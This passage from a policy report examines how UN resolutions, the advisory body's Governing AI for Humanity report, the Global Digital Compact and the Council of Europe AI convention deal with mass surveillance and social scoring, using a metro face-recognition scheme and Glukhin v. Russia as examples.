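The city would have roughly 170 false alerts a day at the laboratory's rate and about three at London's. Much of the gap probably comes from the match threshold, which the police choose. With a stricter threshold, the system flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted ones. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the city also fixes the threshold and the length of the list.

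A lawyer for the passengers would start with the million people a day whom the police have no reason to suspect, most of whom cannot get to work without using the station. To claim that the cameras are necessary, the city must know how many of the 962 people officers would have found by knocking on doors, and the arrest figures do not show this. Eight of London's ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to prove bias, but OHCHR's conditions require the police to show that there is no discriminatory effect, and these cases do not help them do so. Finally, once the cameras are up, a later mayor can quickly add other names to the list.

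The test settles some versions of this scheme and leaves others open:

| Version of the scheme | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The police rely on an internal policy, with no law behind it | Fails, because the interference is not lawful |
| The list includes people who attended opposition rallies | Fails, because the aim is not legitimate |
| The system keeps every passenger's face for a year | Almost certainly fails, like the blanket storage of communications data |
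| A law allows cameras at one station for two days, to find a violent fugitive whom the police expect there | May well pass |
| A law allows permanent cameras at every station, to find 10,000 suspects | Open to real dispute |

The city wants the last version. Under the test, a judge must weigh the importance of the arrests against the effect on the passengers, but the test does not set how many arrests would justify a million scans a day. The judge must also decide which crimes are serious enough, and whether the new cameras are tolerable on top of the ticket records and phone data that the police can already search, so two honest judges could disagree.

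A ban that names mass surveillance would settle the argument only if it defined the term in a way that covered the stations. UNESCO's paragraph 26 contains no such definition.

Under OHCHR's moratorium, the cameras stay off until the police have shown that the system is accurate, fair and independently supervised. A passenger would not have to spend years in court proving that it falls short. If the police succeed, the moratorium can end, and the city would again have to decide whether the arrests are worth the scans.

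## The 2024 advisory report, the Global Digital Compact and the talks that followed

In March 2024, governments adopted part of OHCHR's formula in General Assembly resolution 78/265. The resolution calls on states "to refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that nobody can run without breaching international human rights law, and also of those that "pose undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights" (quoted in Nover, 2024).

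### How close resolution 78/265 comes to OHCHR

The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other countries backed the text, according to UN News (2024). China was one of them. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March (UN General Assembly, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, 2024), so no government had to take a position for or against that sentence.

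The first half of the sentence describes almost exactly the systems that OHCHR wanted banned in 2021, but "refrain" is weaker than a ban. A ban would bind everyone in the country, whereas a government can refrain by switching off its own system while the supplier sells the same software to another country. The Assembly also addressed companies and other users, but it could only ask them to stop.

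The second half replaces OHCHR's moratorium on high-risk systems. Unlike OHCHR, the Assembly set no conditions, and "undue" is open to interpretation. A police chief with cameras at every station entrance could argue that the number of arrests justifies the risk to passengers. The resolution names neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, and it covers only non-military AI.

It was still a step forward, because governments were now calling on one another to stop using applications that are incompatible with human rights law. In resolution 78/213, three months earlier, they had only recognised in the preamble that such applications exist. In ARTICLE 19's *AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, a group of civil society organisations strongly commended the new wording.

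### What the advisory body recommended

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report represents a majority consensus of the body's 39 members, none of whom had to endorse every point. It does not mention social scoring.

The members mention surveillance several times, always as a risk. They write that "invidious AI-enabled surveillance" is increasingly documented, and that the growing use of AI by police and border guards raises concerns about due process and accountability. In their classification of harms, they list surveillance under human dignity, facial recognition under privacy, and tracking in public spaces under freedom of assembly and movement.

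They also commissioned a survey of 348 AI experts from 68 countries. In it, 65% were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in ways that harm individuals, with mass surveillance given as the example. This risk ranked sixth of 14, while damage to the integrity of information ranked first, at 78%. African experts rated their concern about harmful state use at 4.10 out of 5 on average, and those from Asia and the Pacific at 3.57. The experts were invited largely through the body's own networks, so these figures are little evidence of what the public or governments think.

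The only red lines that the members call for outright are military. They consider it essential to mark out unlawful uses, including relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously. They leave other red lines for later. They say that AI research "may one day" need limits like the restrictions on human cloning, and in a footnote they suggest that governments and others might debate prohibiting AI systems that nobody can contain or control. Like the examples Türk gave in September 2026, these civilian examples concern what an AI system can do.

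The report has seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel on AI;
2. a policy dialogue, twice a year, among governments and other interested parties;
3. an exchange where standards bodies compare definitions and technical standards;
4. a network of centres that train officials and researchers and lend them computing power;
5. a global fund for countries that cannot afford these things, with needs estimated at $350 million to $1 billion a year;
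6. a framework for the data used to train AI;
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

None of these proposals would prohibit any use of AI. A government could join the dialogue, pay into the fund and send its officials on courses without giving up any of its surveillance cameras.

The members had several reasons for starting this way. They found that seven countries had joined all seven of the prominent AI initiatives they examined outside the UN, while 118 had joined none. They argue that a red line will be enforceable only if the whole world accepts it and somebody monitors compliance. They also concluded from climate policy that governments need a shared understanding of a problem before they will accept a common response. Many countries also lack the staff and computers to use AI well or to supervise it. None of the world's 100 largest computing clusters was in a developing country.

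The advisory body's mandate included considering a new international agency, and some of the organisations it consulted wanted one with "muscle and teeth". The body decided not to propose one for the time being, because enforcement powers would need a treaty first, member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation, and the body wanted something achievable within a year. It also doubted the usual comparison with nuclear energy, because states control much of the nuclear material and inspectors know what to look for, while powerful AI is spread across companies and countries.

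This argument is reasonable for AI in general but weaker for surveillance. The members themselves say the harm is already well documented, so a lack of science is hardly what stops governments from acting. A future agency might monitor AI that could "cause grave breaches of human rights", which could include mass surveillance. But the possible triggers for creating the agency are uncontrollable systems, systems that nobody can trace to an owner, and signs of superintelligence, none of which would cover ordinary face recognition in a railway station.

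### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. It contains one commitment on surveillance, to ensure that laws on the use of technology "in areas such as surveillance and encryption" comply with international law. Access Now, a digital rights group, quoted this sentence from a late draft. It accepted that the sentence was true but regretted that the Compact generally restates baseline standards instead of advancing them.

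The sentence restates a duty that states already had. For parties to the Covenant, that duty means complying with Article 17 and the necessity and proportionality test, but China has not ratified the Covenant, so it is much less clear which international law its surveillance statutes have to satisfy.

Elsewhere in the Compact, governments promise to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies and to set up safeguards, including human rights due diligence, oversight and remedies. On AI, they promise a risk-based approach and human oversight, and agree to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, the first two items on the advisory body's list. They do not mention social scoring or mass surveillance. The final text applies only to "the non-military domain", a limit missing from the statement of aims in the June draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital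 Compact*.

The Compact is also weaker than the resolution the same governments had adopted six months earlier. ARTICLE 19 points out that the Compact contains no commitment to refrain from or cease using any technology. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is German and liberal, diplomats seeking consensus made the wording vaguer over successive revisions and scaled back OHCHR's role. Civil society groups complained that the Compact did not mention necessity and proportionality in connection with mass surveillance by states.

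Some campaigners were disappointed by the Compact, but one interviewed in CIVICUS's *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights* called the Compact's emphasis on human rights a major victory and welcomed its position against unlawful surveillance technologies. The protection this position offers depends on who decides what is unlawful, because a government that has passed a law permitting its surveillance cameras will consider them lawful.

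| Text | Social scoring | Surveillance | What governments are asked to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHCHR, 2021 | Should be banned for governments | Several techniques, including remote biometric recognition | Ban or suspend systems |
| Resolution 78/265 | Not named | Not named | Refrain from or cease using unlawful or unduly risky AI |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | Not named | Listed as a risk | Build institutions and share knowledge |
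| Global Digital Compact | Not named | One commitment on surveillance laws | Keep those laws in line with international law |

### The scientific panel and the Geneva talks

Resolution 79/325, which created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's 40 experts may therefore document how surveillance affects people but may not recommend a ban.

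The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) was published on 1 July 2026. One of its domains covers human rights, information and democracy, and others include economics and security, according to UN News (2026). The panel warned that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing capacity behind the leading AI systems and that the chance to write common rules may not last, as The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) reported. Secretary-General Guterres told governments not to wait.

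The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It is a forum for discussion and cannot adopt binding rules. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University (2026). Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, told UN News (2026) that no country could deal with the technology alone and that the UN was the body to do it, but she was less sure that its member states would act.

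The United States led the 2024 resolution but changed its position under President Trump. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the country rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

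China wants the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. It led a second Assembly resolution in 2024, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and in 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. The European Union supported the panel and the dialogue, but it already has its own bans and does not need the UN talks to produce them. Developing countries have mainly asked for computing power, training and a say in decisions. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the advisory body listed access to computing and discrimination against marginalised groups among the topics that existing initiatives neglect.

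Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the Geneva meeting as one of several summits, held over about six weeks, that exposed the two countries' disagreement about who should govern AI. Neither country has made limits on surveillance a condition of anything, and governments that came to Geneva seeking computing power had little reason to use their influence to press for such limits.

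### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Ressa had already called for red lines more directly. On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered in New York, she announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who is now the panel's other co-chair, also signed it. Both co-chairs therefore personally support red lines, although the panel they lead is not allowed to propose any.

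The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Their suggested red lines covered uses of AI, such as social scoring, mass surveillance and control of nuclear weapons, and abilities of AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission. The call offered these as examples to start a negotiation and left the definitions to governments.

By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had reached no such agreement. Türk was still calling for one in September, and the next session of the Global Dialogue falls five months after the deadline. A year was very little time to reach an agreement. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade and still have no treaty on them, although 120 states supported one by 2024.

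### Broad agreement or binding limits

Defenders of broad, loosely worded texts can point to the countries that take part. China would not have backed a resolution that named its police cameras, and without China and the United States a global rule would not cover the two countries with most of the computing power. A loose text also gives campaigners and legislators something to quote at home. Critics reply that a government can sign these texts without changing anything, and may even gain some respectability by doing so.

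Chile offers fairly good evidence that UNESCO's Recommendation can influence national legislation. Its government worked with UNESCO to assess the country's readiness for AI, and in May 2024 it sent Congress a bill that cites the Recommendation and would prohibit social scoring and real-time biometric identification in public. But the list of prohibited systems closely follows the EU AI Act, so the bill may have taken its justification from UNESCO but its wording from the EU. The ban on biometric identification also has an exception for public security, the purpose for which most surveillance cameras are used.

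The critics have better evidence on states that already surveil their populations. China supported UNESCO's sentence in 2021 and the General Assembly's in 2024, but its police still use face recognition widely. No UN body has asked China to show which systems it gave up as a result. Loosely worded texts seem to help where a parliament or court is willing to act on them, and to do very little elsewhere.

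The obvious binding alternative is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe may join the treaty, and Canada, Japan and the United States have signed it.

The treaty does not ban social scoring or mass surveillance. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is close to OHCHR's case-by-case approach, except that the assessment is legally required.

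The treaty also does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. It could therefore leave out an intelligence agency that scans a whole country's messages. Human rights law would still apply to the agency, because the exemption assumes that such activities comply with it, and so Article 17 of the Covenant still applies to states that have joined it. Parties also have some choice in how they deal with private companies.

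The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. In autumn 2025, a year after it opened for signature, it had none. The advisory body doubted that treaties of this kind would spread fast or widely enough, even though other countries can join them.

No UN text on AI has led to a judgment that surveillance violated someone's rights, but an older, binding treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, has. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of him online, used face recognition to track him down and arrested him in the metro a few days later. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* that this had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression.

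But Russia had stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, after the Council of Europe expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine. The Court could still rule on events before that date, but it could not make Russia switch off the cameras. A binding limit protects people far more than a UN resolution does in countries that obey courts, but it has so far done little better against governments willing to leave the treaty.
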